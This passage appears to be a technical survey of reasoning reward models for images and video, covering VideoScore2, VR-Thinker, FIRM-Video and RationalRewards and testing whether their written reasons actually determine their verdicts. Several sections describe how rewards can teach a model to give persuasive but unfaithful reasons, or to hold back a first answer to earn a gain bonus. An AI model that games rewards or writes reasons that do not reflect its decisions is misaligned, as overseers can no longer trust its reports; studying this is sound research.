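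The text-only checker has no access to the images, so it can't catch a false statement that fits the verdict. It also can't infer the unstated weight the model gave each advantage. If a rationale lists two advantages of B and one of A but the verdict is A, the checker may flag a contradiction even though the model gave more weight to how well A matches the prompt.

### Does a persuasive reason explain the verdict?

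Reasoning can persuade a second model, the listener, even if it did not produce the first model's verdict. In the example with the red cube and two blue balls, an output that correctly mentions the third ball might bring the listener to 0.9 for image A and earn a reward of 1.70, even if the count did not affect the verdict. This reward can therefore teach a model to give more convincing reasons for its choices without changing how it makes them.

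The listener isn't very independent either. It appears to be a frozen copy of the model being trained, because Gambashidze and colleagues call it "the instruct model" and give it the same symbol as the reference model in the GRPO penalty. If neither copy can count reliably, a false claim about the number of balls could skew the listener's output too.

The formula also favours one-sided arguments, since the listener term can't go below zero. Suppose the model can only guess at random which image people preferred. A balanced comparison that leaves the listener at 0.5 adds nothing to the reward. A forceful argument that moves the listener to 0.95 for one image adds 0.225 if that image is the right one and nothing if it isn't, so it adds about 0.11 on average. Gambashidze and colleagues say that the listener makes outputs better calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy more closely,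 but this part of the reward works against this. Replacing $\max(0, p - 0.5)$ with $p - 0.5$ would remove the advantage, because a misleading argument would then lower the reward by as much as a helpful one raises it.

Gambashidze and colleagues obtained better evidence about faithfulness by replacing the model's reasoning with the fixed sentence "I have finished thinking" and measuring accuracy on the same 5,139 pairs.

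| Training | With reasoning, % | With the fixed sentence, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72 | 73 |
| GRPO with listener | 76 | 70 |

The ordinary GRPO model did just as well without its reasoning, much like UnifiedReward-Think when it answers directly. The listener-trained model scored six points lower without its reasoning, so at least some of its verdicts depend on the reasoning it writes. The accuracy figures for UnifiedReward-Think could not show such a dependence.

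With the fixed sentence, however, the listener-trained model was three points less accurate than the ordinary one. Training therefore also seems to have made it worse at judging without text, which accounts for part of that dependence. And because the experiment removes all of the reasoning, it can't show whether the verdict depends on the content of the reasoning or on the extra computation a model gets from writing several hundred tokens, whatever they are. Inserting the reasoning from a different pair would help to separate the two effects.

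### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Two 2026 studies compared text reward models' written reasons with those of human experts in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two written answers and explain their preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to judge. In mathematics, the same models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. A guess between two answers is right half the time, but guessing rarely solves a maths problem because there are many possible wrong answers.

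Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the expert's and counted it as "flawed" if it missed the main points, so a critique that made a true but minor observation could be counted as flawed. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution but praised its structure, while the expert had objected to historical errors in the other answer.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether a critique was sound. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. Comparing the critique's main points with the expert's instead raised these figures to 92% and 86%. Spotting a contradiction is easier than judging soundness, but these results are a reason to treat the listener study's 10.1% and 8.3% as rough estimates.

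*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split experts' explanations into separate reasons and measured what share of them a model also gave. In one case, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the better of two sets of advertisements. The experts had given four reasons, including a missing product name and a broken length limit. o3 gave three of them, while o3-mini gave none and praised the formatting and emoji. On average, the best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

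Training on verdicts alone lowered this share, both on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing examples.

| Training reward | HelpSteer3, % | Creative writing, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

When the reward covered only verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The verdict rewards were nearly identical with and without the extra supervision, so that part of the training curve did not reveal the decline in the reasons. UnifiedReward-Think and MSRL are also rewarded mainly for correct verdicts. Their reasons may well deteriorate in the same way, but these measurements cover only text.

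Binghai Wang and colleagues reversed the decline by multiplying the verdict reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the experts'. The model therefore gets no reward for a wrong verdict, or for a right verdict with no matching reasons. The 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts were also more accurate, averaging 82.9% on two other benchmarks, compared with 76.8% when the reward covered only verdicts.

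When training rewarded the model only for giving reasons that resembled the experts', it began to give verdicts that didn't follow from those reasons. So neither matching human reasons nor persuading a listener guarantees that a model's stated reasons determine its verdict.

Image and video reward models could use a similar combined reward, but most preference datasets record only which output people chose. Some of the necessary data exists for video. LiFT's annotators wrote a reason for every rating, and VA-Judger's annotators marked the dimensions behind each choice.

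## VideoScore2, VR-Thinker and FIRM-Video: reasoning about video

Annotators watch a whole clip before they explain a rating, but a reward model usually receives only a few still frames, so a human reason may refer to a moment missing from the model's input. VideoScore2 (September 2025), VR-Thinker (October 2025) and FIRM-Video (August 2026) all write reasons for their judgements of video. VideoScore2 learns from expanded human comments, VR-Thinker can request more frames, and FIRM-Video learns from judgements broken into small questions.

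### What a few frames leave out

Many faults in video involve change over time, so a single frame doesn't show them and a few frames show only some of them. A cup may look perfect in every frame but slowly merge with the hand holding it. A ball may roll uphill, or a cyclist in the background may vanish for half a second.

Developers drop frames because each one takes up so much of a VLM's context, the amount of input it can handle at once. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts one frame at about 500 tokens and a step of written reasoning at under 400. Its model starts with eight frames for a pair of videos, four from each. Some clips in VideoGen-RewardBench have about 173 frames, so the model starts with roughly one in 43 of their frames.

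VideoScore2 samples two frames per second, which He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue is enough because most physical faults last longer than half a second. When they trained versions on 17,000 videos at two, four and eight frames per second, average accuracy was 46.9%, 46.9% and 48.1%. But sampling at two frames per second will miss some faults, such as a flicker that repeats ten times a second. The flicker completes exactly five cycles between samples, so every sampled frame has the same brightness.

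Sparse frames can also suggest faults that aren't there. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives its trained model eight frames per clip. The median clip in its training data lasts 3.3 seconds, so neighbouring frames are about 0.4 seconds apart and a bird that crosses the picture quickly will seem to jump. In one published output, the model criticises birds for teleporting, but eight frames aren't enough to tell whether the clip really has that fault.

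### VideoScore2: human comments, expanded by a language model

VideoScore2's predecessor, *VideoScore* (2024), could take up to 128 frames. Its main version scored five aspects of a video with a linear layer and gave no reasons. VideoScore2 writes an analysis, then scores three dimensions from 1 to 5: text alignment, visual quality, and physical and common-sense consistency. Text alignment means much the same as in VideoReward, but visual quality also covers stability over time. The third dimension covers whether anything breaks physical laws or looks abnormal.

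Fifteen annotators rated 27,168 videos that more than 20 generators made from 2,933 prompts. For each dimension, they gave a whole-number score and a short comment, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". Claude Sonnet 4 then received sampled frames and the comments, but not the scores, and wrote a detailed analysis with its own scores. If Claude's score was within one point of the human score, He and colleagues kept the human score. If the scores differed by two points, they averaged the two, and if the difference was three or more, Claude tried again.

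Claude matched the human score on 32% of the 14,853 scores that the team checked. It was one point off on 52%, two points off on 14% and further off on 3%. Under the rules above, the final score differed from Claude's by one point in about two thirds of cases, although He and colleagues describe such mismatches as occasional. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite the analysis to fit the final score, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". GPT-5 mini received the text and the scores but no frames, so it could not check how blurred the video was.

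Zhang and colleagues criticise these expanded explanations as subjective and difficult to verify. The instructions to the two language models support this criticism. Claude had to write as if it hadn't seen the human comments. If an annotator noticed a flicker that none of the sampled frames showed, Claude could report it as its own observation, and VideoScore2 would then learn to describe flicker without any sign of it in the input. GPT-5 mini also had to turn remarks about individual frames into statements about the whole video, which removed the detail a reader would need to find the fault. The explanations still have some basis in what people saw, unlike GPT-4o's comparisons for UnifiedReward-Think.

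Training had two stages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learned to imitate the analyses and scores. Then came GRPO, with a reward that depends only on the three scores:

| Match with the final labels | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three exact | 1.0 |
| Two exact, one off by one | 0.7 |
| One exact, two off by one | 0.4 |
| All three off by one | 0.1 |
| Any score off by two or more | 0 |

Suppose the labels are 4, 3 and 2. Scores of 4, 3 and 4 receive no reward even though two are correct, while scores of 5, 4 and 3 receive a reward of 0.1 even though each is off by one. The rule discourages large errors, but it does not measure whether the analysis is true.

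VideoScore2 separates videos with the same whole-number score by multiplying each video's most likely score by the probability of that score. As printed, this formula can rank a higher-rated video below a lower-rated one. For example, a score of 4 with a probability of 0.6 becomes 2.4, while a score of 3 with a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.7. Averaging all five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would usually avoid this.

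### What VideoScore2's reasons added

On 500 held-out videos, VideoScore2 gave exactly the right score 44.4% of the time, compared with 38.4% for an updated VideoScore, the best of the other models. It was within one point 90.8% of the time. Its lead came from visual quality and text alignment. On physical consistency, the dimension that depends most on what happens between frames, its accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 38.9% for the updated VideoScore, which doesn't give reasons for its scores.

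VideoScore2 had the highest average on four outside benchmarks but came first on only one of them. On VideoGen-RewardBench, it ranked 63.7% of pairs correctly, excluding ties, compared with 73.7% for VideoReward, which had the advantage of sharing the benchmark's annotation scheme. DeScore has since re-tested VideoScore2.

To find out what the reasons contributed, He and colleagues repeated the first training stage without them. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of exact scores, and the last two give preference accuracy with ties included.

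| Benchmark | Trained with reasons | Trained on scores only |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2's own test videos | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| VideoPhy2 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.9 | 59.1 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| T2VQA-DB | 52.4 | 58.6 |

Written reasons made the scores about eight points more accurate and the rankings four to six points less accurate. The rankings may have suffered because, after writing "noticeable blur", the model puts nearly all the probability on 3, which removes the small differences that would separate two similar videos. A developer would want the version with reasons for filtering a dataset by quality, but might do better without them when picking the best of several clips.

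### VR-Thinker: asking for more frames

VR-Thinker compares two videos and can fetch frames while it reasons. After viewing the first eight frames, it writes a summary of what they show, then its reasoning and a provisional answer with a confidence level. The answer names the better video, or a tie, for text alignment, visual quality, motion quality and overall. If its confidence is low, the model requests more frames by number and repeats the process, revising its answer until it gives a final one.

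To save context, the model soon drops the frames it has fetched. By default they stay for one further round, after which only the written summary remains. The approximate cost in tokens is

$$T \approx (N_{\mathrm{in}} + p\,N_{\mathrm{ex}})\,V$$

where $N_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of initial frames, $N_{\mathrm{ex}}$ is the number fetched per round, $p$ is the number of rounds they stay, and $V$ is the cost of one frame. With eight initial frames, eight per request and $p = 1$, the total is about 8,000 tokens however many rounds there are. The drawback is that a mistake in a summary stays in the context after the frames have gone, unless the model fetches them again.

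Training follows the same three stages as UnifiedReward-Think, starting with 1,200 examples written by GPT-4o. The main difference is that Qunzhong Wang and colleagues filter more strictly in the first two stages, keeping an example only if its format is right and all four judgements match the human labels. UnifiedReward-Think's filter checked only the overall verdict.

VR-Thinker's GRPO reward also covers the separate dimensions, and the team justifies this with a simple model of guessing that can be applied to the filter too. Suppose a model finds the decisive evidence in a share $q$ of cases and otherwise picks at random from $N$ possible answers. Its accuracy is $p = q + (1-q)/N$ (this $p$ is not the one above), and the share of lucky answers is

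$$\frac{1-q}{N} = \frac{1-p}{N-1}$$

At 70% accuracy, this means that 15% of answers are correct by luck when the model gives one overall verdict with three options. With four judgements of three options each, there are 81 possible combinations, and the share falls to 0.4%.

Checking every dimension probably helps, but much less than the 1.2% figure implies. The calculation assumes that a guessing model spreads its answers evenly over all 81 combinations, but judgements on different dimensions tend to agree. Suppose one video wins on all four labels in 40% of pairs. A model that ignores the frames, picks a video at random and prefers it on everything would pass the filter 20% of the time. The filter also doesn't check the sentences between the request and the answer.

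An example the team gave GPT-4o to demonstrate the format illustrates this. The first answer rates the videos as tied on motion and visual quality. The model then requests eight frames, and its second summary repeats the first word for word. But the final answer rates Video 1 higher on both dimensions. It includes a general remark about smooth motion and no mention of what the new frames changed.

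### Rewards for changing an answer

In the GRPO stage, half of the accuracy reward depends on the overall verdict and half on the share of correct dimension judgements. The model earns a bonus for improving its answer from one round to the next:

$$r_{\mathrm{gain}} = k\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\left(r_{i+1} - r_i\right) = k\,(r_t - r_1)$$

where $r_i$ is the accuracy reward of the answer in round $i$ and $k$ is 0.2. The intermediate terms cancel, so only the first and last answers count. If one dimension is really a tie and Video 1 wins everything else, a first answer of "tie" throughout has an accuracy reward of 0.17. Going from there to the right answer earns a total of 1.17 for accuracy and gain, while being right from the start earns 1.00. The bonus can therefore teach a model to hold back at first. Qunzhong Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why larger values of $k$ gave no further improvement.

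Another bonus encourages the model to fetch frames when fewer than 20% of its samples for a pair do so. Without it, the model can gradually return to reasoning from text alone, because a badly formed request lowers its reward and many pairs are easy enough to judge from the first frames.

Accuracy fell when the team removed either bonus, and it fell more without the gain bonus. Accuracy also fell when the reward covered only the overall verdict or only the dimensions. GRPO contributed more to accuracy than either earlier stage. Replacing GPT-4o with one of two open eight-billion-parameter models in the first stage made almost no difference by the end of training, so the initial examples seem to have taught mainly the format.

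The most informative ablation replaced the frames the model requested with random ones from the same videos, and accuracy dropped clearly. This is direct evidence that the fetched frames affect the verdict, although some of the drop may come from the mismatch between the random frames and those the model had just written that it would receive.

### How much did fetching frames gain?

VR-Thinker's main results are 82.3% on the video part of GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties. UnifiedReward-Think's developers had reported the same two figures for their model, but it scored lower when VR-Thinker's developers, Qunzhong Wang and colleagues, tested it.

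| Model | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think, as first reported | 82.3 | 80.5 | – |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 8 frames | 80.4 | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 32 frames | 81.0 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 256 frames | 79.8 | 78.7 | 73.1 |
| VR-Thinker | 82.3 | 80.5 | 75.6 |

VR-Thinker's main comparison is with the eight-frame version of UnifiedReward-Think, over which it gains 1.9, 1.4 and 3.7 points. The gains shrink to 1.3, 0.7 and 2.5 points against the best frame setting in each column. GenAI-Bench has fewer than 1,900 video pairs, so a gain of 1.3 points there is at most about 25 pairs and could be due to chance. The gains over the eight-frame version are larger when tied pairs count (4.0, 2.1 and 4.5 points), but VR-Thinker was trained with ties as a possible answer, while UnifiedReward-Think had no tied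 pairs in its training data.

The two models also have different backbones. VR-Thinker uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UnifiedReward, with a backbone of the same family and size, reached 82.5% on the same part of GenAI-Bench without long reasoning or fetched frames. A different team measured that figure, so the results are not strictly comparable, but there is little reason to credit the fetched frames for VR-Thinker's average result.

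The evidence for fetching frames is stronger on long videos. On the tenth of each benchmark with the longest videos, UnifiedReward-Think scored 2.3 to 4.0 points below its overall accuracy, while VR-Thinker dropped less than one point. VR-Thinker's lead grew to 5.0 points on GenAI-Bench, 2.9 on VideoGen-RewardBench and 5.2 on MJ-Bench-Video. On the tenth with the longest prompts, the lead grew much less, to 2.1, 2.5 and 4.2 points, which is consistent with the fetched frames explaining the gain on long videos. The GenAI-Bench subset has fewer than 200 pairs, so a 5.0-point lead there amounts to fewer than ten pairs. The baseline also appears to be the eight-frame version of UnifiedReward-Think, and a 32-frame version might have closed part of the gap.

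The "long" videos in these benchmarks last only a few seconds. The method should matter more for videos that last minutes, where 32 evenly spaced frames would miss almost everything.

On one A800 graphics processor, VR-Thinker takes 7.6 seconds per judgement. UnifiedReward-Think takes 5.4 seconds with eight frames and 10.3 with 32, and runs out of memory with 256. UnifiedReward, answering directly, takes 0.9 seconds with eight frames.

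Qunzhong Wang and colleagues describe a typical failure they call "overly cautious" reasoning. Given the caption "a girl is walking forward, camera moves down" and a second video of an empty street, the model requested more frames in case the girl appeared between the first ones, but she did not. They consider this wasted effort because the better video was already obvious. Still, four frames can't show that nobody walks through a scene, so a model should probably check more frames before concluding that.

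### FIRM-Video: checking before scoring

Zhang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and Tongji University, worry that free-form reasons may only justify a score the model would have given anyway. Their data pipeline therefore first answers a list of questions, then calculates the score from the answers. It builds the list differently for each of three dimensions.

For instruction following, a text model, Qwen3-32B, splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance $m_i$ from 1 to 5. A proprietary VLM then answers them from the frames, with brief visual evidence for each answer. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the video meets:

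$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i z_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Take the prompt "a red cube rolls past two blue balls", with these invented weights and answers.

| Question | Importance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube? | 5 | Yes |
| Is the cube red? | 3 | Yes |
| Are there exactly two balls? | 4 | No |
| Are the balls blue? | 3 | Yes |
| Does the cube roll past the balls? | 5 | Yes |

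The score is 16/20, or 0.80, which the pipeline's cut-offs turn into a rating of 3 out of 5. Only a perfect score earns a 5. A requirement that the VLM can't verify counts as unmet, so if the cube rolled between two sampled frames and the last answer became "no", the score would fall to 0.55 and the rating to 2.

World coherence, which covers physics, motion and stable shapes, can't start from the prompt, because a fault may affect something the prompt never mentions. A large VLM first lists the objects and actions in the video without access to the prompt. Qwen3-32B writes questions about each one, using the prompt only to avoid penalising intended fantasy, and the proprietary VLM answers whether each fault occurs. The score is

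$$s = \frac{\sum_t \alpha_t c_t}{\sum_t \alpha_t}$$

where $c_t$ is the share of questions about target $t$ that revealed no fault, and $\alpha_t$ is a weight from 1 to 5. If a cube with weight 5 fails one of four questions and a background tree with weight 1 fails both of its two, the score is $(5 \times 0.75 + 0)/6 = 0.625$, again a rating of 3. Averaging within each target keeps a crowded scene from losing points just because it prompts more questions.

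For perceptual quality, the VLM receives a fixed list of common defects, such as blur and flicker, and writes a rationale and a score directly, without a formula connecting its answers to the score.

For the first two dimensions, Qwen3-32B turns the answers into a paragraph after the score has been derived from them. If the rewriting is accurate, the paragraph describes what determined the score, though the answers can still be wrong about the video. In VideoScore2's data, by contrast, GPT-5 mini adjusted the reasons to suit a score that came from elsewhere.

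### From the checklist to the trained model

The full pipeline is too slow for routine use, so Zhang and colleagues ran it on 29,348 videos, most of them from VideoScore2's dataset, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the resulting paragraphs and ratings. The trained model, FIRM-Video-8B, writes a short rationale and a rating for one dimension at a time. It imitates the pipeline's output without building a checklist or calculating a weighted share, so its rating doesn't have to follow from its rationale.

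Human experts rated 250 other videos for a new benchmark. The table gives the average distance from their ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Instruction following | World coherence | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| FIRM-Video-8B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
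| Full pipeline | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

FIRM-Video-8B keeps most of the pipeline's accuracy, and its largest gain is on world coherence. Part of its lead over GPT-5 comes from using the scale as the experts do. The rank correlation with the experts' coherence ratings, which ignores differences in how the scale is used, is 0.53 for FIRM-Video-8B, 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So FIRM-Video-8B orders videos about as well as these much larger models. The full pipeline reaches 0.63, which is better evidence for the checklists.

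Zhang and colleagues also used the model to choose the best of eight videos from each of three generators. VBench, an automatic test suite, rated the choices as follows.

| Generator | Random choice | VideoScore2 | FIRM-Video-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie-Base | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 78.6 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.4 |

FIRM-Video-8B won in all three cases, but it picked videos separately for each of VBench's 16 dimensions, using whichever of its three scores was most relevant. A developer who needs one video that is good on every dimension may gain less. The team has not yet used FIRM-Video-8B to train a generator, so the reward model's resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

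### Can a reader check the reasons?

| Model | What the reasons describe | Help in finding the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | The video as a whole | None, since the training data turned remarks about single frames into general ones |
| VR-Thinker | Groups of frames, often in general terms | The numbers of the frames it requested |
| FIRM-Video-8B | Particular objects, actions and missing requirements | Occasional remarks about the eight frames, but no frame numbers |

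FIRM-Video-8B's outputs contain the most specific claims. For a prompt about a breakfast table, one criticism was that the bananas were whole instead of sliced, which anyone can check in a single frame. Such claims need checking, because the model's outputs for this same video conflict. The output on instruction following describes a bowl of cereal, as the prompt requested, while the output on world coherence describes a bowl of yoghurt beside a pile of cereal flakes. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, and the first may just repeat the prompt.

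Claims about motion are harder to check. When FIRM-Video-8B writes that cyclists flicker in and out of existence, a reader has to search the whole clip. VR-Thinker's requests would narrow the search to a few numbered frames, but its reasons often don't describe those frames or identify which one matters. None of the three models reliably gives both a specific claim and the frames that support it. The FIRM-Video pipeline comes closest, since it records an answer and brief visual evidence for every instruction-following question. However, the trained model does not output that record.

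Numbered frames also let researchers test whether VR-Thinker's reasons are faithful. If its stated reason for preferring Video 1 is that a hand deforms in certain frames of Video 2, a researcher could replace those frames with clean ones and see whether the preference changes. The random-frame ablation is a crude version of this test, and it measured only average accuracy. The reasons given by VideoScore2 and FIRM-Video-8B don't identify which frames to replace, so a researcher would first have to find the alleged fault by hand.

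## RationalRewards: explanations recovered from preference labels

VideoScore2's annotators wrote a comment for every score, but most preference datasets record only which image people chose. HPDv3, for example, has more than a million choices without reasons. RationalRewards, from April 2026, tries to recover the reasons by telling a large VLM which image won and having it explain why. Haozhe Wang and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the University of Waterloo and Alibaba, then train a smaller model to write such explanations without being told which image won. They also claim that writing reasons before scores makes a reward model harder to hack.

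### From a label to a written comparison

RationalRewards starts with 80,000 labelled image pairs, 50,000 from text-to-image datasets, including HPDv3, and 30,000 from EditReward, a dataset of image edits. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the prompt, both images and a line stating which one people preferred. It compares the images on fit with the prompt, physical and visual quality, and the accuracy of any requested lettering. For each of these, it writes a justification, scores both images from 1 to 4 and names a winner. Edits also get a score for preserving the rest of the original picture.

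The teacher needs the label because it often misjudges pairs without it. UnifiedReward-Think discards wrong verdicts in its second training stage, which leaves out the pairs that are hardest for the model. A teacher given the label can write explanations for those pairs too.

The teacher then receives each of its comparisons without the label and predicts which image the comparison favours. Only comparisons for which the prediction matches the label are kept. About 72% pass, which leaves some 57,600 pairs. The student, Qwen3-VL-8B, then learns by ordinary fine-tuning to write these comparisons from the prompt and images alone.

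Reinforcement learning also needs scores for single images, so the teacher assesses each image separately, with the accepted comparison as a hint, and the student learns from these assessments too. The team instructs the teacher not to mention the hint and to write as if the judgement were its own. The team acknowledges that such a score may still depend on the other image in the pair. For example, the dull but correct picture of the red cube and two blue balls might score higher for fit because the other picture had three balls.

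### What the objective rewards

Let $x$ stand for the prompt and both images, $y$ for the human label and $z$ for a rationale. A model that writes a rationale before its verdict gives the right label a probability of

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers every text the model could write, so nobody can calculate it directly. Haozhe Wang and colleagues instead use a standard lower bound, known as the evidence lower bound:

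$$\log P(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(y \mid x, z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,P(z \mid x)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the teacher's rationales, given the label. The first term is high when those rationales make the right verdict likely, and the filter is meant to raise this term. The second term penalises rationales that the student would rarely write without the label. Because the teacher is fixed, the student can reduce this penalty only by making the teacher's rationales more likely, which is what ordinary fine-tuning on them does.

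Suppose the student has two possible rationales for the cube images. It mentions the third ball with probability 0.3 and the better light with probability 0.7. It then picks image A with probability 0.9 if it mentioned the ball and 0.2 if it mentioned the light, so it picks A 41% of the time overall. The teacher, which is given the label that A won, always mentions the ball. The first term is then $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$ and the penalty is $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$, so the bound is −1.31. If training raises the student's probability of mentioning the ball to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.22, the bound rises to −0.33, and the student picks A 76% of the time.

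But a rationale can do well on this objective without explaining anything. If the rationale were only the letter "A" and the verdict matched it, the first term would be zero, its maximum, and the bound would exactly equal the log-probability of the right label. The team counts a rationale as explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference, so a bare label qualifies. The teacher writes about balls and light because of the format of the instructions.

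### What the filter can catch

The filter's formula keeps a rationale if

$$\arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{teacher}}(y' \mid x, z) = y$$

and $x$ includes the images. If the teacher did see them at this point, it could often recover the label without reading the rationale. However, the instructions printed in the appendix to *RationalRewards* contain only the user's request and the rationale. The label therefore has to come from the text, as the method requires.

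The teacher can easily tell which image the comparison favours, because the text includes all the scores, the winner on each dimension and a summary. Without the images, the teacher also can't catch a false statement that supports the right choice. For example, if the comparison wrongly describes image B as having five balls instead of three, A still wins and the text passes.

The team says the filter removes hallucinations, such as a sunset that isn't in the picture. It catches them only when the invented detail makes the comparison favour the wrong image or neither. Other rejected texts ignored the label or were too vague to favour either image. A failure rate of 28% is high for a teacher that was given the answer. Some failures probably come from mislabelled or nearly even pairs, so the filter may improve the labels but leave the student fewer difficult examples.

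The teacher's explanation can also be true of the images without being the reason people chose one over the other. For example, people may have preferred A for its colours, while the teacher, asked to justify the choice, cited the extra ball in B. The paper compares this kind of explanation to experts putting their evidence into words after forming a judgement. The datasets don't record people's reasons, so nobody can check whether the teacher's explanations match them.

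The student model writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons can affect the verdict. But in every training example, the teacher model was given the winner before it wrote its justification. The student may therefore learn to choose a winner as it starts writing and then justify that choice.

### Accuracy against general judges

The table gives preference accuracy on the 1,000 text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues measured the general VLMs and older reward models, and Haozhe Wang and colleagues measured their own models.

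| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| *Trained reward models* | |
| ImageReward | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 58.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 |
| RationalRewards, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3 |
| RationalRewards, on Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2 |
| *General VLMs* | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (the teacher) | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 |

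The student matches a teacher four times its size because the human labels gave it information the teacher lacks on its own. The team describes the student as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is true on GenAI-Bench, where it scored 69.8% on images against Gemini's 66.2%, but here it is more than six points behind.

As a control, the team trained the same 8B model on the same amount of text from the teacher, but without the label hint. Accuracy was 57.4%, two points below the untrained model. The team attributes the gain to its way of producing rationales rather than to the larger teacher. However, the control also lacked the human preferences that the hints supplied. An 8B model trained to predict those preferences without rationales might have done just as well, but the team didn't train one.

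The closest available comparison is between models with similar backbones. RationalRewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 2.5 points ahead of UnifiedReward, which Hu and colleagues list with the same backbone, and 2.1 ahead of HPSv3. With 1,000 pairs, each model's score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so these leads could be due to chance. On EditReward's own benchmark, this version of RationalRewards scored 63.6%, against 57.0% for the EditReward model, a discriminative scorer that also uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmark has 133 pairs, so the lead is about nine pairs.

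Needing less training data is a clearer advantage, though a smaller one than the paper claims. RationalRewards reports using 10 to 20 times less data than comparable models. That is about right for HPSv3, which used more than a million pairs, but EditReward used 200,000, only 2.5 times as many as RationalRewards. The student also benefits from what the teacher learned in its own training, as the paper notes.

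Specialised training helps a small VLM, but for most of these models it didn't make up for a weaker backbone. Hu and colleagues suggest that many reward models misjudge images from newer generators because they learned from older generators' images. How they selected pairs may also have affected the ranking slightly. They discarded pairs on which nine judges were nearly unanimous, and those judges included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B but not Gemini 3 Pro or the trained reward models.

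*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.0% for a newer, specialised nine-billion-parameter model, above GPT-5 and 2.4 points below Gemini 3 Pro, the best general judge in the table. Its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also given the human preference when it wrote the training examples. Since the teacher and the backbone are both newer than those of RationalRewards, the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed.

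Sampling more judgements at test time adds little. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgements per pair. On average across the benchmark's four tasks, the GPT and Gemini models they tried gained about one point, and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing.

### Training generators on the scores

A model that compares pairs well may still score single images badly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 59.4% of the benchmark when it compared two images but on only 26.5% when it scored them one at a time. A result so far below 50% probably means that many pairs got equal scores and counted as errors. With learned scoring rules, the same model reached 62.5% when scoring one image at a time. The accuracies for RationalRewards come from pairwise comparison, so they don't show how reliable the single-image scores used to train a generator are.

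The team used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method for image generators. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt, and RationalRewards writes an assessment of each. The reward is the average of the scores $s_d$ over the set $D$ of dimensions that apply:

$$r(x, c) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} s_d(x, c)$$

where $x$ is now a single image and $c$ is the prompt. Each reward is then compared with the group average, and training moves the generator towards the better images and away from the worse ones.

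The generator therefore learns from one number per image, as it would with HPSv3. If the picture with two balls gets 4 for fit and 2 for quality, and the picture with three balls gets 2 and 4, both have a reward of 3. The written assessments explain how the two pictures differ, but that information is lost when the scores are combined.

On UniGenBench++, a test of text-to-image generation, the overall scores were as follows. MultiReward is a scalar reward without written reasons.

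| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |

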